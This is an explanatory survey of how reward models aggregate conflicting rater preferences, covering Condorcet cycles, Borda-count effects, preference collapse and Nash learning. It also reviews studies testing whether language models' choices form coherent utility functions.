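Suppose a third of the raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which is Condorcet's cycle. To fit these figures, A must score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A, so A would have to score 2.08 more than itself. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the same three figures in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no single score can fit such preferences.

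The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts that raters will split evenly on every pair. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the one for A against C by more.

These scores are coherent, but they would be the same if no rater saw any difference between the responses. Their coherence comes from the form of the reward model, not from agreement among the raters. In the third step, training on equal scores does not change how often the language model uses each response. If it wrote A 80 per cent of the time before training, it will still do so afterwards, even though every rater had a definite ranking.

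### Whose preferences the scores follow

When raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by the Borda count, which here is each response's total number of wins. If a response's predicted wins differ from its actual wins, adjusting its score to narrow the gap improves the fit, so the two are equal at the best fit. A response with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins. It therefore has more actual wins too. Dong and colleagues credit the result to Siththaranjan and colleagues, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that direct preference optimization also follows the Borda count.

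The highest-scoring option can therefore differ from the one most raters prefer. In the five-person committee described earlier, three members rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. The best-fitting scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B scores highest even though three of the five members prefer A.

| Preference | Members who hold it | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
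| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

B comes first even though most members prefer A. But if the members compare A with B ten times as often as they compare either with C, the best fit puts A first and predicts that 58 per cent prefer it to B. So whoever decides which pairs the raters see can influence the ranking, much as the chair of the council could by choosing the order of the votes.

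When there are only two responses, the majority's favourite always scores higher. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives the example of raters of whom 60 per cent prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats. How often the trained model still gives the minority's preferred answers depends on the penalty in the third step. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives a formula for the result of training, in which β is the strength of the penalty. If the original model gives both kinds of answer equally often, the trained model's ratio of direct answers to answers with caveats is (60/40)^(1/β). With β at 1, 60 per cent of its answers are direct. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 58 to 1. With no penalty, the caveats disappear entirely, which researchers call preference collapse.

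People who hold minority views on several matters do even worse. If raters also split 60 to 40 on length and on formality, and their views on the three matters are unrelated, a system that always follows the majority matches the preferences of only 22 per cent of them on all three.

The scores also don't add up how strongly people feel, although Harsanyi's theorem would require this. Suppose that for 60 per cent of raters, A is worth 2 points more than B, and for the other 40 per cent, B is worth 10 points more than A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group picks A 88 per cent of the time and the second group almost never picks it. A therefore wins 53 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although B is worth 2.8 points more on average. A rater can't choose B more than 100 per cent of the time, so a very strong preference counts little more than a fairly strong one.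 *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that no method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons.

Averaging people's values directly can give the majority disproportionate power, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) show in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* They studied a proposal for self-driving cars that represents each person's values as a list of weights, such as how much the age of a potential victim matters, and averages the lists. In their model, a minority wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population. For example, a 30 per cent minority wins 26 per cent of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases, but only 13 per cent if they agree on a sixth. Members of the majority can also exaggerate their weights to cancel out the minority's. If both groups report strategically and settle on fixed answers that neither wants to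 change, the majority wins every dispute.

### How likely a cycle is among many responses

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, barring exact ties, scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. The scores don't have to predict the size of the majority, so the result covers every reward model that gives each response a single score, not just Bradley–Terry.

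They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent as the number of responses grows and the number of raters stays fixed at three or more. Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of raters, but the theorem does not show that more raters make cycles more likely.

Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three raters rank the responses at random, any three responses have a 5.6 per cent chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate sets of three, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least about 44 per cent. With 300 responses, it is over 99 per cent.

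Liu and colleagues prove the result for two kinds of random ranking. In the first, every ranking is equally likely. In the second, the Luce model, each response has a weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down by repeatedly picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are, so no response is overwhelmingly better than the rest.

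Real raters probably have more in common than this. Voters do, and national elections rarely have cycles. Even in the Luce model, if the list of responses is fixed and their weights differ, adding raters makes cycles rarer, as adding wine tasters did. The theorem also counts a single cycle anywhere, even among responses the system would hardly ever give. It shows that we cannot expect a score to match every majority across an enormous range of responses, but it does not show that the score will be wrong about many of them.

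### Why more detail does not remove the conflict

A reward model reduces each response to a list of numbers, its representation, and computes a score from that list, so two responses with the same list must get the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that the model's avoidable error is the sum of two parts: the information it loses by treating different responses alike, and the disagreement that no score can fit. A more detailed representation reduces the first part but can increase the second by exposing more preference cycles.

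Of the three responses in the example's cycle, A has only the first of two features, B has only the second, and C has both. A model given only the first feature cannot tell A from C. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B, so its data average to an even split with no cycle. A model given both features can tell all three responses apart, but the preferences it has to fit then form a cycle. Both models predict even splits, so their total error is the same, but it comes from different sources.

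Dong and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on real ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. As they made the representations more detailed, the first part of the error fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They take this as evidence that too much detail can hurt. But extra detail can't worsen a model's best possible fit, because the model can give that detail zero weight. Any rise in the total must therefore come from how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores.

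### What comparisons of pairs cannot reveal

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that if each rater compares only one pair, a developer who wants to avoid the conflict cannot, in general, find out which groups of raters disagree, however many raters there are. In their proof, half the raters have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, so every pair splits evenly, as it would if all the raters tossed coins.

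Asking each rater to choose among three responses can distinguish a divided group from one that chooses at random. Suppose the responses are casual, neutral and formal. Half the raters score the neutral response 2 points above the casual one and the formal response 2 points above the neutral one, while the other half do the reverse. About 44 per cent of all raters would then pick the casual response, 12 per cent the neutral one and 44 per cent the formal one. If raters chose at random, each response would be picked a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from economics to show that choices among three options can reveal the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires sufficiently varied responses, and they apply it to raters who score responses by adding up weighted features.

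*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when raters with no preference must pick a response, their choices look the same in anonymous data as lasting differences between people, and no statistical method can separate the two. Asking the same rater again would help, because someone with a firm preference will usually repeat their choice, while someone guessing will repeat it only half the time.

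Inconsistent raters can change the combined result considerably. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of ratings and found that people's inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions, so pooling would not cancel them out. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful. This does not show that the new verdicts were better, because the remaining raters may also have had different values from those removed.

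### An experiment on raters and aggregation methods

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much these choices affect a finished system. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. Participants rated every response on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Most responses had two or more raters, who disagreed about 85 per cent of the time. Men rated the responses 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did.

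The researchers then trained seven language models on different parts of the data, using direct preference optimization. Models trained on women's ratings produced responses that were 0.035 less toxic on the study's scale than those of models trained on men's ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and those trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'.

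The method of combining ratings made a larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with a model without this training.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating separately | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings of each response | −0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Took the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
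| Kept only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, which majority voting discards. Models trained only on responses with full agreement did poorly, but this is weak evidence for their conclusion, because raters agreed on only about 15 per cent of responses and those models therefore had far less training data. Averaging and majority voting are easier to compare, since each leaves at most one rating per response. Averaging did much better, perhaps because it reflects how toxic each rater found the response.

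A less toxic model does not necessarily represent its raters more faithfully, because a group that sees little harm in a response may not want the model to avoid it. The experiment used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate toxicity. Its ratings matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time, but they may be closer to some groups' views than to others'. The experiment therefore shows that the aggregation rule changes how a model behaves, but not which rule is fairest. It also did not test whether the models' preferences were coherent.

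### Training without a single score

Google DeepMind has proposed a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a reward. The developer trains a model to predict how many raters would prefer one response to another, without scoring either. The developer then trains two language models against each other, each to write responses that raters would prefer to the other's, until neither can do better by changing how often it gives each response.

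In the three-group example, the models end up giving A, B and C each a third of the time. This mixture wins half of the comparisons against any single response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show that the method approximates a known voting rule that picks the winner by a weighted lottery. They recommend it because ordinary reward training can go against the majority, as the Borda count did in the committee of five.

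The method protects minorities only when no response beats every other by majority preference. Liu and colleagues prove that if one does, the system always gives that response, even if it beats each rival by only 51 per cent to 49. Under their assumptions about random rankings, such winners become rare as the number of responses grows. With three raters, quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the chance that one exists. But *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no smooth way of learning from pairwise preferences can guarantee that the outcome matches a chosen target, such as giving direct answers 60 per cent of the time because 60 per cent of raters want them.

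The system also loses some coherence, because its choice between two responses depends on which others are available. It gives A and B equally often when C is available, but if C became unavailable it would always give A, because most raters prefer A to B. Comparing responses directly also takes more computation. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 calculations, while comparing every pair takes 4,950.

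Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the scores but add a cyclic part. In their model, the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B is

r(A) − r(B) + c(A, B),

where c(A, B) is positive if the cycle favours A and negative if it favours B. For the three groups, the scores are equal and the cyclic part is 0.69 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model correctly predicts that two thirds of raters will prefer the first response in each pair. The model computes the cyclic part from a short list of numbers for each response, which avoids running the whole language model separately on every pair.

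Adding the cyclic part to the scores improved results by only 1.23 per cent for one small language model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Either cycles matter little in this test, or the model has trouble learning them. The developer must still decide what the system should do when raters' preferences form a cycle, because there is no longer a single number to maximise. Huang and colleagues handle this by having models compete, starting with the scores and gradually introducing the cyclic part.

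### Separate rewards for different people

Gârbacea proposes that AI systems learn each user's preferences instead of combining everyone's. This would remove the conflict between users who prefer direct answers and those who prefer cautious ones, because one user's answer need not affect another's. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15 to 30 per cent better than models that treated everyone alike.

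Chidambaram and colleagues train a separate model for each type of rater. Their method alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each type and improving each type's model. When a new user's type is unknown, they use a single model chosen to limit the worst group's regret, which is how much less reward a group gets than it would from its own model. This protects small groups but can make most users somewhat worse off.

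Personal rewards can also trap people in their existing views, and they give a system detailed knowledge that could help it manipulate them. Gârbacea would therefore apply the same safety limits to everyone. But people disagree about what counts as harmful, so whoever sets those limits still has to combine preferences, and on the questions where a mistake could do the most damage. Personalisation also doesn't make an individual's preferences consistent. If a user's answers form a cycle, their personal reward would hide it, just as the reward for the three groups did.

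### Choosing the aggregation rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers already use an aggregation rule, usually without examining it, and should choose one deliberately. They give an example with 23 voters. Four rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, and three well-known rules each put a different option first:

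| Rule | How it ranks the options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | By total points (C 25, B 24, A 20) | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, then repeats | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, here 12 to 11 for A over B | B, C, A |

With balanced comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward would put C first, but a developer who fitted one might not realise that this result depended on the choice of voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that developers could build other voting rules into training.

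Arrow's theorem still applies when a developer chooses a voting rule explicitly, so the developer has to decide which of its conditions to give up. Some rules also need full rankings, which take raters longer to provide than comparisons of pairs. And a language model can write endless different responses, unlike an election with its fixed list of candidates, so the developer must first decide what the raters are voting on. Conitzer and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including single responses and the probability that a system gives each response.

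The right rule for combining ratings also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the developer's judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the system behaves. If raters are checking whether a medical answer is accurate, they provide evidence, and pooling their answers can cancel their errors. If they are deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion, and they have authority as representatives of the public, their disagreement should not be averaged away as error. A developer who combines both kinds of rating in one reward applies the same rule to both.

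## Whether language models trained on many people's writing have coherent values

The scores in a reward model are always transitive, but a language model trained on them can still make inconsistent choices. Developers train language models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text by millions of people. Post-training, which includes the reward training just described, turns the resulting base model into an assistant with a particular character.

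A base model learns how often the writers of its training text say things, not what they think on average. Pre-training could therefore average out the writers' inconsistencies, as a large panel averages out wine tasters' mistakes, or it could make the model store many incompatible outlooks and answer from a different one each time. Suppose the model makes each choice as often as the writers do. If the writers share an order of preference and depart from it at random, the model's most frequent answers will follow that order. But if they are divided into three equal groups, as in Condorcet's example, its most frequent answers will form a cycle.

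### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. Testing all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so they sampled about 9,000, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value. They asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and the models could answer only "A" or "B".

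They then fitted a utility function in which the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average. If outcomes x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y) and standard deviations σ(x) and σ(y), then

chance of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. With averages of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, the model should choose x 92 per cent of the time.

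The researchers fitted the utilities to some pairs and used them to predict the more frequent choice in others. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the predictions were right for 92.0 per cent of pairs, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

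Larger models also came closer to expected utility theory, in that their utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time.

In tests of consistency over time, however, GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, the pattern that leads groups with mixed discount factors to reverse their plans. Combining the writing of people who differ in patience could produce this pattern, but a model could also learn it from people who each discount the future hyperbolically.

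Some choices depended on the order of the options. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. That is plausible here, because GPT-4o chose $10,000 over the car in both orders and the car over $1,000 in both orders. But because of the averaging, the fitted utilities describe a model's choices across many questions, while a user who asks once gets an answer that may depend on the order.

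A coherent utility function can also describe objectionable values. By the researchers' calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

### Testing whether a better option does better

A utility function that fits a model's preferences over one list of outcomes may no longer fit if the outcomes change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for failures of this kind by testing transitivity. If a model prefers A to B, and prefers an improved version of A to A, it should also prefer the improved version to B.

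The researchers started from the same list, which they count as 510 outcomes, and selected 100 that could be made better or worse by changing one property. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, making a seven-step ladder. In an example from *Incoherent Values?*, a summary by the researchers' own lab, MINT, the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. On the lowest step the person feels a faint flicker of contentment, and on the highest they feel happier than ever before.

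The researchers compared every step with the same 30 alternatives, such as saving an alligator from death, and asked about each pair 20 times. This gave 3,000 curves for each model. Each curve showed how often the model chose each of the seven steps over one alternative. A curve passed if it never fell from one step to the next.

When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time. But on average only 59.5 per cent of their curves passed. The table shows the share that passed for each model, with and without reasoning (writing out its thinking before answering).

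| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mistral Small | – | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 Base | 10.1% | – |

In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning mattered more than size. It raised scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, and Nano, the smallest model, scored higher with reasoning than the full-size model without it. Mini scored higher than the full-size model whether or not both used reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply grow with scale, contrary to Mazeika and colleagues. They suggest that distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, may make the small model more coherent.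 Three sizes from one family are limited evidence against a trend across 23 models, but scale doesn't easily explain Llama 3.1 8B's score either.

Reasoning does not always help. It lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score by almost nine points. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that reasoning usually made older models' choices less transitive. When DeepSeek-chat-v2 compared article summaries in sets of five, its choices were free of cycles in 93 per cent of sets without written reasoning and 79 per cent with it. For Llama 2 7B, the figure fell from 88 to 43 per cent. The paper suggests that the models applied a different standard each time they reasoned.

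### Whether the ladder test mistakes noise for incoherence

A curve fails if it dips even once in the six places between its seven steps, so a low score can come from a few small errors. If dips occur at random in one place out of twelve, (11/12)⁶, or 59 per cent, of curves will have none, which is almost exactly the average score. A model that avoids a dip in 92 per cent of places can therefore fail on two curves in five.

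The results for GPT-5.4 Mini show how much the method of counting matters. *Incoherent Values?* gives it 54.1 per cent without reasoning, which corresponds to about 90 per cent of steps if its dips are random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the earlier utility-fitting method on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.3 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The two experiments used different outcomes, but their findings on the model's consistency may differ less than the headline figures suggest.

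A dip is also not necessarily a cycle. Suppose a model chooses the fifth step over an alternative 95 per cent of the time and the sixth step over the same alternative 90 per cent of the time. This dip makes the curve fail, although the model clearly prefers both steps to the alternative. For a cycle, the model would have to choose the alternative over the better step more often than not, while still choosing the worse step over the alternative more often than not.

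Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the objection that their test is too strict. They found that curves without dips explained 93 per cent of the variation in the data on average, and that 77 per cent of the curves had a statistically significant trend. They take this as evidence that the models respond to the ladders without putting every step in order. It also means that most of the curves are close to what a coherent chooser would produce.

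However, random variation between answers probably doesn't explain most of the dips. The models ran at a setting that makes them give nearly the same answer each time, and most choices were close to unanimous. The dips are more likely to come from how the questions are worded, so asking the same question more often would not remove them, as with the tasters' shared bias.

Flaws in some of the ladders may have caused drops in the curves. In the alligator example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve fell at the fourth and seventh steps. The fourth step is the short original sentence, while the others describe the feeling at length. The seventh mentions involuntary laughter and tears, which might put a reader off. The researchers had asked another model, GPT-5.5, whether each step changed only the intended property. Of 146 ladders, nine passed completely, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers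 did not exclude ladders for inconclusive results.

The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model that always chooses whichever option is listed first scores 50 per cent on every step once the orders are averaged, so it passes whatever the outcomes are. A model that always prefers saving the alligator to ten minutes of happiness also passes, which is reasonable. This matters for Opus 4.6, whose average curve was notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent of its curves passed but only 58.0 per cent had a significant trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without clear evidence that a better step made any difference.

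### Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

GLM-4.5 Base scored 10.1 per cent, while its post-trained version, GLM-4.5 Hybrid, scored over 70 per cent both with and without reasoning. MINT regards this as strong support for the view that a base model contains many possible characters and that post-training selects among them. If so, an assistant's coherence comes mainly from post-training rather than from averaging over authors.

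The comparison is not fully direct because the researchers measured the two models differently. They counted the post-trained model's answers, but calculated the base model's choices from the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". Answers that are nearly always the same produce many ties, and ties count as passes. Exact probabilities almost never tie, so a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point could make a curve fail. Seven values in random order with no ties would rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, so 10.1 per cent is far from random.

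A low score may not mean incoherence either. A chooser who consistently preferred less happiness to more would fail almost every curve and still have transitive preferences. Ajayi and colleagues attribute the base model's result to strong trends in the wrong direction. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that 87.4 per cent of its curves passed a test for rising trends. They did not have the base model compare the steps of a ladder directly, which would have shown whether it ranked them as intended.

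A base model may also not respond to a question by choosing an answer, because it is trained to continue text and learns to answer questions in post-training. For this reason, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) does not treat differences between small base models and their post-trained versions as effects on judgement. Post-training makes a model usable as a judge and also changes what it knows, and the comparison cannot separate the two. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base selected the same answer option on 95 to 100 per cent of the questions, so its answers reveal little about values.

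### Looking for several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the idea of many outlooks more directly. They asked seven post-trained models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had no factual answer. One asked which of two jokes is funnier, and the other, from the online Moral Machine experiment, asked which of two people a runaway car should hit. The remaining two tasks asked which American city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. They asked each question in four wordings and with the items in both orders, then pooled the repeated answers.

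The researchers first tested whether one ordering plus random noise could explain the choices. Under this explanation, each item has a fixed score, and independent noise from the same distribution is added to every score before each choice. The choices must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity: if a language model usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. All seven language models violated this rule more than such noise would predict, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

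Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, however noisy they are. This is too strong, because their test covers only independent noise with the same distribution for every item. The utility function of Mazeika and colleagues lets some outcomes vary more than others, so it can break the rule even with a single ordering. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 0.5 for B and C but 4 for A, because A is vague and the model interprets it very differently each time.

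| Choice | Chance |
|---|---|
| A over B | 60% |
| B over C | 92% |
| A over C | 69% |

On average the model values A most, then B, then C, but it chooses A over C much less often than it chooses B over C, which violates the rule. Noise that affects several comparisons together could also produce violations, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish it from multiple orderings.

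### What the mixture explains

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. It describes the model as if it picked one ordering at random before each answer, according to fixed weights. The model then either chooses between the two options with equal chances, with probability α, or uses the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose α is 0.2 and the first ordering's scores give A a 75 per cent chance against B. Under that ordering, the model chooses A 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 70 per cent of the time. If that ordering has a weight of 60 per cent, and the model chooses A 30 per cent of the time under a second ordering with a weight of 40 per cent, it chooses A 54 per cent of the time overall.

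The table gives the effective number of orderings, which accounts for their weights. Two equally weighted orderings count as 2, while two with weights of 90 and 10 per cent count as about 1.4. An asterisk marks results from fits the researchers considered unreliable.

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
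| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |

To check that the extra orderings were not just fitting noise, the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture predicted most sets of choices at least as well as a single ordering did. The improvement was largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and populations.

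In eight of the 28 cases, one ordering was enough. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ordering on the Moral Machine, but its choices there failed the test for independent noise. Something other than several orderings must have caused that failure, so failing the test is not in itself evidence for them.

The factual tasks are a larger problem for the idea that the orderings are systems of values. The effective number averages 2.4 on jokes and the Moral Machine and 2.3 on the factual tasks. DeepSeek-R1 14B places Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the country, third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. These orderings disagree about a fact rather than a value. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion" and distinguish it from moral disagreement, but their method finds both in the same way. Similar confusion could therefore also explain some of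 the orderings in the moral task.

Differences in prompt wording could explain others. The researchers fitted the mixtures to answers pooled across all their prompts, some of which told the model to play a role, such as a professional comedian. If the model ranked jokes differently when playing a comedian, pooling its answers would make it seem to have two orderings, just as pooling the adviser's choices combined rankings she held on different days.

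The human answers to the Moral Machine provide the best evidence that some orderings reflect real outlooks. The mixture divides these answers into three orderings. The main one (59 per cent weight) gives priority to children and pregnant women. Another (26 per cent) gives priority to doctors, executives and people who obey the crossing signal. Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembles the main human one (correlation 0.68). Since people disagree about such cases, a model could have learned both outlooks from text, with post-training then favouring one. But the researchers did not test Gemma 4's base model, so they cannot show that this happened.

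### Whether coherence comes from the data, post-training or the fitted model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and they suggest that overlapping pre-training data is the reason. This would fit the averaging view, since larger models might learn the common tendencies in the text more accurately. But they list only post-trained chat models. Developers train such models towards similar ideals of helpfulness and harmlessness, which could also make the models' preferences alike, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

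Comparing models with the same pre-training and different post-training is a better way to separate the effects of the two. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) did this with Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1 70B, which share base weights. Their preferences over 15 outcomes had a correlation of only 0.05, while Llama's had correlations of 0.57 to 0.60 with those of models from the DeepSeek, GLM and GPT families. This suggests that post-training accounts for the difference. However, Hermes gave a usable answer only 37.1 per cent of the time, and its preferences had a correlation of at most 0.26 with those of any other model, so noise may explain much of the difference.

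*Whose Norms?* (2026) tested whether models favour cultural norms or an individual's preferences when the two conflict. Post-training moved Llama and, to a lesser extent, Qwen towards individual preferences, but it moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards cultural norms. A developer that trains its assistant towards one character may make it more coherent without giving it the same values as other developers' assistants.

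Training can give a model a coherent utility function. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained an open model to choose investments with a set level of risk aversion, then recovered that level from its choices among sets of options it had not seen in training. Broader values may not carry over to new questions as well. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Qwen3-8B's average strength of preference was 30 to 35 on questions its post-training had covered, but 9 to 20 on others.

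Ajayi and colleagues find that models are least consistent on religion and personal freedom, and suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. Without reasoning, 40 per cent of curves about religion and 38 per cent of those about personal freedom passed, compared with 68 per cent for life and species. That explanation would support the view that models store incompatible outlooks, but the religion figure comes from a single ladder and the personal-freedom figure from three, so a few badly worded steps could account for the gap.

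Fitting a utility function can also make a model's choices look more coherent than they are. The function is transitive by construction, although predicting new choices is a real test, which a model choosing at random would fail. Mazeika and colleagues judged those predictions by the more frequent choice in each pair. Suppose a model answers from one ranking 60 per cent of the time and from its exact reverse the other 40 per cent. Its more frequent choices always follow the first ranking, so a utility function could predict all of them. The split would still be visible in the strength of the preferences, because the model would choose its favoured option only 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o chose its favoured option 90.3 per cent of the time on average, which rules out such an even split on most pairs but leaves room for a less frequent second ordering.

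Chawla and colleagues' method has the same limitation, since each ordering in a mixture is transitive by construction. Their results show that several coherent orderings can predict a model's choices, but not that the model contains them. They suggest looking for independent evidence in the models' written reasoning or internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues could use internal activity to predict an outcome's fitted utility in larger models, but hardly at all in the smallest.

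Newer tests show that coherence on one kind of question does not guarantee coherence on another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of choices across the seven models, but there was a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports high transitivity in economic choices, but treats whether models ignore economically irrelevant features of a question as a separate issue.

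*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) asked six models for numerical judgements about the same offers in several ways, and found that no model's answers could all be explained by one set of dollar values. The answers sometimes conflicted about which offer was better, much as people may choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. A shopping assistant built on such a model could therefore recommend a different product depending on how its designers had it estimate each product's value.
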